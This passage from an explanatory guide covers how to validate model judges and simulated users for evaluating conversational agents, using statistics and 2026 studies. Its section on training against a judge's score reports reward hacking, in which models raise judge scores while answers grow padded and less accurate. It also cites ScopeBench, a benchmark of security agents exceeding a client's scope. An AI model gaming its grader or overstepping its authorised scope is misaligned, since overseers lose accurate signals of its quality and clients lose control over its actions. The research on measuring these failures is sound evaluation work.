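Tang and colleagues also had the 21 judges score the conversations in 100 of the pairs one at a time, from 1 to 10. They counted the higher-scored conversation as the judge's choice and gave half credit for ties. The resulting ranking of judges had a correlation of 0.809 with the ranking from direct comparison of the same pairs. Some of the difference may be due to chance, but rankings from random samples of a tenth of the main results had a correlation above 0.95 with the full ranking.

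Comparing two conversations and grading one test different abilities. In a comparison, the judge can see from the better conversation how an agent could have handled the difficulty, which makes the fault easier to notice. A judge grading a single conversation has to supply that standard itself and apply it consistently. For example, a judge that gives every fluent conversation an 8 would score most pairs as ties, but might still choose correctly when it has to pick one. The average gap between the scores for good and faulty conversations was more than 4 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and less than 1 for the three weakest judges.

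An insurer that monitors its agent's daily conversations has nothing to compare each one with, so it should choose its judge by the results for grading single conversations. If it is deciding between two versions of the agent and can test both in the same situations, the results for comparing conversations are more relevant.

### What planted faults leave out

A planted fault is synthetic, isolated and chosen in advance. Each of these makes the test cleaner and less like a real conversation.

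The intake conversation would fail RankJudge's checks because it contains more than one fault. A judge that reported only the remark about coverage would find a real fault but miss the line about June, which is more likely to get the claim denied. RankJudge can't show whether a judge stops at the first fault it finds or how it weighs several mild faults.

Every pair in RankJudge also contains a fault, so the direct comparison never shows how a judge treats a conversation without one. Evaluators therefore need both sensitivity, the share of real faults that a judge flags, and specificity, the share of faultless cases that it leaves unflagged. Sensitivity can be misleading without specificity. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in the runs of a simulated support agent and kept the clean original of each. One small model flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also every clean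 one.

Mohammadi therefore subtracts the share of clean originals that a judge flags from the share of faulty copies it flags. A larger model that was given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply flagged 34–76% of the copies with four types of fault, such as a refund without an eligibility check. None of these faults changed the reply, so the judge had no way to detect them, and it flagged the clean originals just as often, which made the difference zero. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it caught all the faults of these types and flagged none of 100 clean runs. It was still poor at detecting promises that the agent had no basis for, such as "you should be covered". It always caught one of the four invented promises, but caught the other three only once in 42 cases. These were small, older models, so the method is more useful than the exact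 rates.

Because RankJudge chooses its faults in advance, it can also give the judge a list of seven types that includes the right answer, whereas a company's rubric may not cover the faults its agent makes. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines faults that arose naturally in an agent that takes orders for a coffee chain. In one batch, the automatic quality gate caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that human reviewers had found, and in a later batch of 100 conversations it caught none.

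The title suggests that the judge missed more than it did. The gate used only crashes and a few fixed checks, not the judge's scores. In 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and 114 of them described problems with the basket or confirming the order. It filed 113 of those under "brand voice", because the rubric's only other headings were intent and personalisation. A test with planted faults and a complete list of types would not have revealed this problem.

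*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a judge's error rates can depend on the transcripts it reads. A judge that finds one agent's obvious mistakes may therefore miss a better agent's subtle ones. The insurer could make its own test more realistic by planting faults that adjusters have complained about, putting several in some conversations and none in others, and giving the judge its everyday rubric.

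### Training an agent on a judge's score

Developers also use judges' scores to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + judge's bias + random noise.

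Training raises the judge's score, but the gain can come from better responses or from the judge's biases. If the judge rewards tidy bullet points regardless of their content, the model will learn to write tidy bullet points. When the score rises this way but quality doesn't improve, researchers call it reward hacking.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) recorded this during training in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both judges' scores rose at first. After about 240 steps, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's continued to rise, to 72%. A constant difference in strictness between the judges can't explain why one score fell while the other rose.

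A better judge reduces the problem. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, took the criteria a model had newly learned to satisfy according to its training judge, and measured the share that a panel of three stronger judges unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS 120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both training judges made the same kinds of mistake: they accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims the answer only implied, or accepted the right topic in place of the right claim.

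Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. After a model was trained with the stronger judge, the panel, using the rubric, preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of medical questions. When the same panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and very little was for penalising errors or padding.

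Lukassen and colleagues found that current judges tend to score padded answers lower, so the 78.4% may be somewhat too high. The same trained model also continued to improve on HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, although that too mostly rewards answers for what they include. But the number of incorrect claims rose during training, which a bias against long answers can't explain.

Yang and colleagues tried leaving out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them. On science questions, this raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50% to about 57%. The score still fell from its peak, but less steeply.

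Training on a judge's score can also work. Acikgoz and colleagues used one to reward a model for its clarifying questions and confirmed the gain with a separate measure of task success. An insurer that trained its intake agent on the rubric would need a similar outside measure, such as how often adjusters still have to phone the customer for a missing fact.

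## How is a judge checked against people, and its score corrected?

Before an insurer relies on a model judge to monitor real conversations, it should run a validation study that compares the judge's verdicts with people's on a sample. The study also measures the judge's error rates, which the insurer can use to correct the fault rates calculated from its verdicts.

### Running a validation study

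The insurer first draws a sample of conversations that covers the situations it cares about. For their booking benchmark, Winata and colleagues sampled 60 conversations, 15 from each of four complexity levels. A purely random sample often contains too few faults. If the intake agent discusses coverage in 3% of conversations, a random sample of 100 will include about three examples, too few to estimate how often the judge misses this fault. Evaluators can therefore add conversations that the judge has flagged, and adjust for this afterwards.

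Several people then label each conversation without consulting each other. They should get the same rubric and material as the judge, but not the name of the agent's model or the judge's verdict. Someone who knows the judge found a fault will look harder for one. The insurer measures how well they agree, takes the majority verdict as the reference, and compares the judge's verdict with it.

Caldwell and colleagues checked the judge in *ScopeBench*, their test of whether security agents respect a client's limits, in two ways. First, five people marked the out-of-scope tool calls in 100 calibration transcripts. A transcript counted as a violation if at least three of them had marked a call in it. The researchers had access to these transcripts while developing the judge, so good results might not carry over to new ones. An expert therefore audited 100 transcripts from the main study without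 seeing the model's name or the judge's verdict. All 100 came from runs in which the automatic check had not proved a violation, and the judge had flagged half of them.

The expert confirmed 36 of the 50 flagged runs as violations and found none among the other 50. In the full study, the judge flagged only 27% of such runs, so the researchers weighted the two halves to match that rate.

| Judge's verdict | Runs in the full study | Violations in the audit | Estimated violations | Estimated clean runs |
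|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 331 | 36 of 50 | 238 | 93 |
| Not flagged | 882 | 0 of 50 | 0 | 882 |

The judge's estimated specificity is therefore 882/(882 + 93), or 90.5%. Without the weighting it would be 50/64, or 78%, because the audit contained a disproportionately large share of flagged runs. The estimated sensitivity is 100%, but this is uncertain. Finding no violations in 50 unflagged runs is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 6% among unflagged runs, which would lower the sensitivity to about 82%.

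### How much agreement is due to chance?

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high even if the raters never find the same fault. Suppose two adjusters read the same 100 conversations and each flags five for discussing coverage, but they never flag the same one. They agree on the 90 that neither flagged, so their raw agreement is 90%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

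κ = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>).

Here *P*<sub>o</sub> is the raw agreement and *P*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if each rater flagged as many conversations as they actually did, but at random. By chance, both adjusters would leave a conversation unflagged 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time and both would flag it 0.25% of the time, so *P*<sub>e</sub> is 90.5%. Kappa is −0.05, slightly worse than chance. If four of the five conversations were on both lists, raw agreement would rise only to 98%, but kappa would rise to 0.79.

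Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of raters, and copes with missing labels and ordered scales. It is

α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> / *D*<sub>e</sub>,

where *D*<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement to expect by chance. The evaluator chooses how to measure disagreement. On a scale of 1 to 5, a common choice is the squared difference, so ratings of 4 and 5 count as a disagreement of 1, while ratings of 1 and 5 count as 16. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

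Correcting for chance agreement can change how good a judge looks. According to *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of the reference verdicts on MT-Bench, but its kappa was only 0.51. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 69% agreement.

Kappa also depends on how common the fault is. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a kappa of 0.80 when half the conversations are faulty, but only 0.43 when 5% are. In an extreme case from *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), ratings of legal summaries' form matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11 because nearly all the ratings fell in one category. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha.

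*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of coding agents, attributes some judges' negative kappas largely to the rarity of violations. Rarity does affect kappa, but that doesn't show that those judges can find violations. An insurer with the same problem needs more faulty conversations in its sample. It should then report sensitivity and specificity, which don't depend directly on how common the fault is.

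It should also report agreement for each criterion. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three judges had an average kappa of 0.66 with the human consensus, but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. An insurer that saw only the average might trust a judge on the criterion where it agreed least with people.

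### When people disagree with each other

Low agreement between people is often evidence that the criterion is unclear. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), annotators decided whether a model had held its position or given in to a user. On the 30 cases that two people labelled, they agreed with each other about as poorly (kappa 0.40) as they did with the judge (0.41–0.47). Most of the disagreement was about partial surrender, so a clearer definition of "partial" would probably have helped more than a better judge.

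The calibration set for *ScopeBench* shows why evaluators should separate clear cases from contested ones. Its five annotators agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.64, and were unanimous on 68 of the 100 transcripts. The judge matched 67 of those 68. Over all 100, it flagged every violation the majority had found, but also nine of the 26 transcripts the majority had considered in scope, a specificity of 65.4%. In eight of those nine, one or two annotators had also seen a violation, so the judge was stricter than the majority but rarely contradicted all five annotators.

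A judge's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how well another person would have done. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for judges that rate descriptions of software. Six people had rated how well messages explained the reason for a code change. When the researchers compared each person with the median of the other five, the human alpha was 0.78, slightly higher than GPT-4's alpha of 0.75 with the median of all six. The people's alpha with each other was lower, at 0.69, but it isn't comparable with GPT-4's because a median smooths out individual quirks and is easier to match than one person's rating.

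Contested cases can mislead even with this fairer baseline. On the summaries of code that people disagreed about most, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the median was 0.41–0.45, and a held-out person's was about zero. He and colleagues then put a person in the judge's place, used the other two raters to decide which summaries were contested, and found that the person had a similar lead. The lead came from the selection, because when an evaluator picks cases on which certain raters disagree, those raters will necessarily agree poorly and anyone else will look good by comparison.

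Across all cases, people beat the best judge from each original study. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than those older judges. The researchers reused the original prompts, which may not have suited these newer models.

How the insurer should handle a contested case depends on why the adjusters disagreed. If one adjuster missed a sentence, a second reading will settle it. If the adjusters understand "view on coverage" differently, the insurer should rewrite the criterion and have them label the conversations again. If they still disagree, a majority vote can produce a label, but the insurer should report the judge's results on those cases separately.

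### More than one defensible verdict

One person can also find two verdicts reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the rating form accepts only one. Suppose an adjuster and a judge would each accept "A burst pipe is a common claim" as either a view on coverage or small talk. If the adjuster ticks "no view" and the judge ticks "view", their answers count as a disagreement even though they interpret the sentence the same way.

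Guerdan and colleagues propose that raters mark every verdict they consider reasonable. The evaluator then compares how often people and the judge accept each verdict. If 80% of adjusters accept "view" and the judge accepts it in 70% of its repeated gradings, their acceptance rates are close, even if they would have chosen different verdicts when limited to one.

Letting raters accept more than one answer can change which judge looks best. In a test on toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight judges when raters had to pick one answer. When both answers could count, its decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than those of Mistral Small, which had ranked seventh. The human labels allowed only one answer, so the researchers had to assume how often people would have accepted the other. The 30% figure depends on those assumptions, and the models are old.

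The simplest remedy is a rule for resolving such cases, like the insurer's rule against suggesting how likely payment is. Another is a "both are reasonable" option with instructions on when to use it. An insurer that already has single-answer labels needn't relabel every case, because in these experiments about 100 cases labelled in both ways were enough to choose a judge almost as well as with complete data.

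### Correcting the fault rate

Even a good judge can report a misleading fault rate. Suppose the intake agent discusses coverage in 5% of conversations, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It correctly flags 4.5% of all conversations and wrongly flags 9.5%, so it reports a fault rate of 14%.

In general, the judge flags real faults at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and clean conversations at a rate of one minus its specificity:

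flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the intake agent, that is (0.14 + 0.90 − 1)/0.80 = 5%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges, with an interval that reflects uncertainty about both the flagged rate and the judge's error rates.

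Caldwell and colleagues applied the correction to the results in *ScopeBench*. Code had proved violations in 9.4% of Claude Opus 4.8's restricted runs, and the judge flagged 22.7% of the rest. Taken at face value, the violation rate is

9.4% + 90.6% × 22.7% = 30.0%,

which gives an adherence of 70.0%. The proved violations need no correction. For the other runs, the audited error rates give

(0.227 + 0.905 − 1) / (1 + 0.905 − 1) = 14.6%.

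The corrected violation rate is 9.4% + 90.6% × 14.6% = 22.6%, so adherence rises to 77.4% (95% interval: 63.2% to 90.8%). Caldwell and colleagues treat the uncorrected figure as their main result and use the corrected one to check how much the judge's errors could matter.

### When the correction fails

The correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. Its denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is called Youden's *J*. A perfect judge has a *J* of 1, and a judge that flags faulty and clean conversations equally often has a *J* of 0. Any error in the numerator is divided by *J*, so with a *J* of 0.2, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate becomes five points in the corrected rate.

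A small or unrepresentative audit can do as much damage. The *ScopeBench* calibration set contained only 26 transcripts that the majority considered in scope, and many of those were contested. If the researchers had used its specificity of 65.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, the formula would have given a violation rate of −18% for the runs without a proved violation. After setting this to zero, they would have reported adherence of 90.6% instead of 77.4%.

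Lee and colleagues also worked out when the corrected rate is more precise than an estimate from people labelling a random sample of the same size. Even if the judge can grade unlimited conversations, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both. At 90%, the correction helps only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. For a fault in 5% of conversations and a sensitivity of 90%, their formula implies a required specificity of about 97%. None of seven judges met the condition on a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier set, even GPT-4.1-mini met it. An insurer may therefore get a better estimate of how common a rare fault is by having adjusters read a few hundred random conversations.

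The most serious failure occurs when the judge's error rates differ between the agents it compares. Suppose two versions of the intake agent both discuss coverage in 20% of conversations. One says "you should be covered", which the judge detects 95% of the time, and the other only hints at coverage, which the judge detects 60% of the time. With a specificity of 95% for both, the judge flags 23% of the first version's conversations and 16% of the second's. If the insurer corrects both figures using the first version's error rates, it gets 20% and 12%. The correction widens the gap from 7 percentage points to about 8, even though the true rates are equal.

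Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, rated it 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting the scores with one set of error rates for both models widened that false gap to 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). The judge's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the new interval for Gemma ran from 64 points worse to 53 points better, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

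Fiedler got better results with PPI++, which starts from the human-labelled rate and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's rate on all the answers and its rate on the labelled ones. If the judge is weak, the adjustment shrinks towards zero and the estimate stays close to the human-labelled rate. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimated lead of 14.9 points was too large. The method normally needs human labels for each agent. Lee and colleagues show that adjustments of this kind can be biased when faults are more or less common in the labelled sample than in the full set, so the insurer can't simply fill the sample with faulty conversations.

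Checking beforehand whether the judge's error rates differ between models helps but doesn't guarantee a sound result. On maths questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in the judge's *J* between the two models, whose true accuracy was almost equal. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. When a comparison is this close, an insurer should have people label conversations from both agents before deciding which is better.

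*ScopeBench* uses one set of error rates for all eight models, which makes one result look doubtful. The judge flagged 9.3% of the Trinity-large-thinking runs that had no proved violation, slightly less than the judge's estimated false-alarm rate of 9.5%. The correction therefore treats all 16 of these flagged runs as false alarms, although the expert had confirmed 72% of the flagged runs in the audit.

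### How many conversations are enough?

Suppose the insurer wants to know whether a new version of its agent has raised the share of faultless conversations from 80% to 85%. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of conversations needed for each version is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)²,

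where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two shares. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. Here, *n* = 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900 independent conversations per version. A rise to 90% would need only about 200, and a rise to 82% about 6,000.

These figures assume the judge makes no errors. With a judge that has 90% sensitivity and specificity, the rise from 80% to 85% would appear as a rise from 74% to 78%. Detecting this smaller difference takes about 1,800 conversations per version, even if the insurer knows the judge's error rates exactly. Running both versions on the same scenarios usually reduces the number needed, because differences in difficulty largely cancel out.

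Grading five turns in each of 180 conversations would not give the insurer the 900 independent verdicts it needs. If a customer is confused or the agent misreads its instructions in turn 1, several later turns may go wrong for the same reason, so five turns from one conversation provide less information than five turns from separate conversations. A common approximation of the number of independent turns is the total number of turns divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of turns per conversation and ρ is the correlation between verdicts within a conversation. With a correlation of 0.3, the 900 turns provide about as much information as 410 independent ones.

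The same problem arises when a judge applies several criteria to one text. Rao and Callison-Burch found that giving a judge five worked examples raised its accuracy on chemistry answers from 78.0% to 80.7% over 819 verdicts. They did not report a significance test that assumes independent verdicts, because many of the verdicts concerned the same student's answer.

Repeated runs of one scenario are related too. Each model in *ScopeBench* had 180 restricted runs from only 30 tasks, so Caldwell and colleagues calculated their intervals by repeatedly drawing whole tasks at random. Claude Opus 4.8's uncorrected adherence was 70.0%, with an interval of 57.2% to 81.7%. Treating the runs as independent would have given about 63% to 77%. The wider interval is roughly what 54 independent runs would produce, so an insurer with a limited budget should write more scenarios before repeating existing ones.

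### Does the score measure the right quality?

Agreement with people doesn't make a judge's score valid, because the people and the judge may miss the same errors. Suppose an intake agent's summary leaves out the customer's statement that the pipe burst last weekend. Five adjusters who read only the summary couldn't notice the omission. They might all call the summary clear and complete, and the judge might give it the same rating.

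Content validity is how well the criteria cover the quality being measured. To check it for question quality, the insurer could collect the reasons adjusters had to phone customers back and match each one to a criterion. If a third of the calls concerned something no criterion mentions, such as whether the customer rents the property, the score would leave out part of question quality, however well the judge applied the rubric.

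Discriminant validity means that the score differs from measures of related but separate qualities, such as politeness. Rao and Callison-Burch built a set of chats in which some replies are factually wrong but sound natural. A judge that distinguishes the two criteria should score such a reply low for accuracy and high for naturalness. The insurer could write a curt version of the intake conversation in which the agent asks who has seen the pipe, and a warm version in which it doesn't. The curt version should score higher for question quality. In real conversations, some correlation with politeness is normal because a good agent may be both polite and thorough, but a correlation near 1 would suggest that the judge is grading on general impression.

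Predictive validity is how well the score predicts later results that matter. For the intake agent, one such result is whether the adjuster has to phone the customer for a missing fact. Complicated claims lead to more calls whatever the agent does, so the insurer should compare conversations about similar claims. It should also hide the scores from the adjusters, who might otherwise phone customers just because the score was low.

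A judge's scores can rank agents differently from even an immediate measure of success. On the booking tasks, the judge used by Winata and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-nano 4.38 out of 5 for helpfulness and GPT-OSS-20B 3.39. But GPT-5.4-nano had an estimated 20% chance of passing a task at least once in three attempts, compared with 37% for GPT-OSS-20B. The pass rate is strict and has its own faults, so this doesn't prove that the helpfulness score is wrong. An insurer that found a similar conflict should still read the conversations where the two measures disagree before using either to choose an agent.

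## Can a simulated user stand in for a real one?

An agent's score in a test conversation depends partly on who plays the customer. An evaluator can replay a customer's recorded messages, have a language model play the customer, or recruit people to play the role.

### Why a recorded conversation stops fitting

Replaying a recording is cheap, and every agent receives identical messages. It works well when the user's messages don't depend on the agent's replies, as in Peart and colleagues' scripted test of distress cues, or when the evaluator grades only the next reply. But in *TurnWise* (2026), a test that supplies the conversation so far, models' scores changed when a weaker model had written the earlier replies, although their ranking usually didn't.

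Recorded user messages may no longer make sense once the agent asks a new question. Suppose the insurer improves its intake agent and tests it by replaying the customer's five messages. In turn 3, the new version asks, "Has a plumber looked at the pipe?" The next recorded message is "Yes, I took some. Will the insurance pay for this?", which answered a question about photographs. The new version might conclude that a plumber has looked at the pipe. Even if it notices the mismatch, it can't get an answer from the recording, and a judge could mark it down because its better question made the conversation muddled.

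Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* that a recorded conversation doesn't show how the user would have replied to a different agent. A simulated user has to keep the real user's aims while adapting what it says to the agent.

### Writing the customer's part

A simulated user needs a goal, some private facts and rules for revealing them. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) describes how tau2-bench provides these. Each task has a private brief covering the user's personality, their goal, and what they do and don't know. Under standing rules, the simulated user must not invent missing information and must continue until it has met its goal. Another rule covers when to reveal facts: "Wait for the agent to ask for specific information before providing it."

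A brief for the intake test might read:

> You are reporting water damage and want to know whether the insurer will pay. You know that a pipe burst last weekend, that your neighbour thinks the leak began in June, and that a plumber came on Sunday and found a split pipe. You don't know what your policy covers. Start with the burst pipe, and mention the neighbour when you describe the damage. Mention the plumber only if the agent asks who has seen or repaired the pipe. If the agent doesn't say whether the insurer will pay, ask again. Write short messages. Stop when the agent confirms that it has sent your report.

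The evaluator can also describe to the simulator how the user writes. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o was too polite and wordy when it played users, probably because its developers had trained it to be an assistant. The researchers added profiles covering more than 25 traits, such as message length, grammar and how the user gives feedback.

Having a model extract such a profile from a real conversation is convenient, but the profile may attribute the agent's ideas to the user. In one example from Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, a user wanted a voice assistant, and the agent suggested two particular speech models. The extracted profile listed both as the user's own requirements. A profile taken from the intake conversation could similarly record that the customer believes the loss is covered, when that belief came from the agent.

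### Politer and easier to serve than people

In a Carnegie Mellon study, Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play tau-bench's customers and ran 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks with the same agent. They found large differences between the simulators' behaviour and people's. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. Polite expressions appeared in 49% of GPT-4o's messages and 15% of people's. One model trained to imitate users gave nearly twice as many names, order numbers and similar details per message as people did.

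In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. The human needed eight turns and GPT-4o needed three.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. It succeeded less often with the four models trained specially to imitate users, but the researchers attribute this to those models' trouble following the task's instructions rather than to realism.

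People's mistakes as role-players may explain some of the gap. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. The user alone was responsible for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated users. Real customers would make some of the same mistakes, such as giving an ambiguous request, but they are less likely than participants to forget part of an errand because it is their own. The 63.6% may therefore be somewhat lower than the agent's success rate with real customers.

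Simulated users also tend to give higher ratings than real users. When GPT-5.1 completed the participants' survey for the same conversations, its average rating for how human the agent seemed was higher than theirs by 55% of the scale, and its overall rating was higher by 18% of the scale. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

Better prompting doesn't easily fix the behaviour. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the model resembled people less overall. *AutoSim* (2026), a study of simulated search users, found that simulated messages were still easy to tell from real ones after repeated prompt improvements.

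Training a model to simulate customers may work better than prompting one. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026), small models fine-tuned to act as customers performed well, while conversations from a prompted GPT-4o-mini scored very low for realism. But the specially trained models in the Carnegie Mellon study did poorly, so an insurer should probably train a simulator on its own customers' conversations rather than use a ready-made one.

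### The choice of simulator and the customers it represents

Seshadri and colleagues used four models to simulate the customer in tau-bench's shop tasks, always with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An insurer that upgraded its simulator between two tests could mistake a difference of this size for an improvement in its agent.

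They then recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks, chosen to cover six levels of difficulty based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. With American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and in only 39.0% on those where its simulated success rate was 60%. Chance may explain part of the first result, since the agent can fail five times in a row on a task it sometimes completes, but it is a less likely explanation for the second.

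The agent also served some people worse than others. It succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with White speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 percentage points, although only 22 people in that age group were AAVE speakers. Simulated success rates differed from real ones by an average of 11.7 points for SAE speakers and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the simulation matched Indian participants as poorly as it matched AAVE speakers. The standard simulated user has no dialect or age, so an insurer that tested only with it would not discover such gaps.

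### Does the simulator follow its instructions?

A simulator can also spoil a test by not following its instructions. To measure this, Jain and Sandhu had Claude Opus 4.8 turn the simulated user's instructions into four to eight criteria for each of 375 customer-service tasks. Seven models played the user, with GPT-5.5 as the agent, and Opus graded the user's side of each conversation against the criteria. Gemini 3.5 Flash met every criterion in 86% of its conversations, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4-mini.

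The simulated user committed a violation in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded. The most common violation was giving information before the agent asked for it, as when one simulator opened with its name and phone number. Giving information early lowered the agent's success rate by only about 4 percentage points on average, whereas the rate fell by about 52 points when the simulator strayed from its goal. The benchmark's reward is therefore a poor indicator of whether the simulator gave information early.

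The judge's grading of the simulated user isn't fully reliable. In the phone-support tasks, the simulated user sometimes had to change a setting on its own device, and code could check whether it had. It failed to make a required change in 54 conversations, but the judge passed it on every criterion in 23 of them.

A perfect score would also show only that the simulator followed its instructions. Real customers volunteer information without being asked, as the customer with the burst pipe did with the neighbour's opinion. A simulator that never did this would suit a planted-gap test but would imitate that customer poorly.

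### Damaging simulators on purpose

Researchers have proposed several sets of measures for judging simulators, and Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested them in November 2026 by damaging a simulator in ten ways. They used real sessions in which people had worked with agents on websites, games and similar projects. For each kind of damage, they replayed a session twice with the same agent, once with a normal simulated user and once with a damaged one. The examples below show how the damage might look in the intake test.

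| Damage | What the simulated customer might do |
|---|---|
| Favours one agent | Excuses mistakes by one version of the intake agent but not the other |
| Carries over a grudge | Distrusts a new agent because the original one was unhelpful |
| Approves broken work | Says "perfect" when the agent repeats the wrong policy number |
| Stops early | Leaves before the agent can ask about the pipe |
| Reveals everything at once | Mentions the plumber in the first message |
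| Changes the goal | Asks for a repair instead of reporting a claim |
| Drops its requirements | No longer minds if the adjuster phones at work |
| Changes its writing style | Writes like a lawyer |
| Does the agent's job | Works out the cause and dictates the summary |
| Changes language | Continues in Chinese after an English opening |

A set of measures counted as detecting a kind of damage if at least one measure in the set reliably scored the damaged version lower. The measures from *SimulatorArena* detected six of the ten kinds, as did those from *SWE-Together* (2026), a test of coding agents. Those from a toolkit called VISTA detected five, and the behavioural index from the Carnegie Mellon study detected none. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own set detected all ten.

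That perfect result is less impressive than it sounds, because the same researchers designed both the damage and the winning measures. Some of the detections were also weak. For early stopping, their best measure of individual conversations scored the normal version higher in 56% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Their measures of group behaviour did not detect this damage. The normal simulator talked for longer than real users, so cutting it short made it look more realistic.

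The Carnegie Mellon index was also at a disadvantage. It compares word patterns across a whole group of customer-service conversations, so it was unlikely to detect that one user wanted a different website. None of the four existing sets detected favouritism, which is more worrying because favouritism can directly change which agent wins a comparison.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then used their measures to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions. The first score shows how well each simulator reproduced a ranking of nine agents based on real users' reactions. The second compares the behaviour of the simulated users as a group with that of real users, and the third shows whether each simulated user kept to the original person's goal, requirements and style.

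| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Group behaviour | Individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their profile method with Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| SimulatorArena's method with GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Their profile method with Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Their profile method with Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| tau2-bench's method with GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B, a model trained to play users | 27 | 82 | 61 |

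No simulator led on all three measures. An insurer choosing between two agents would care most about the first column, and the simulator that did best there came fourth on group behaviour and joint fourth on individual users.

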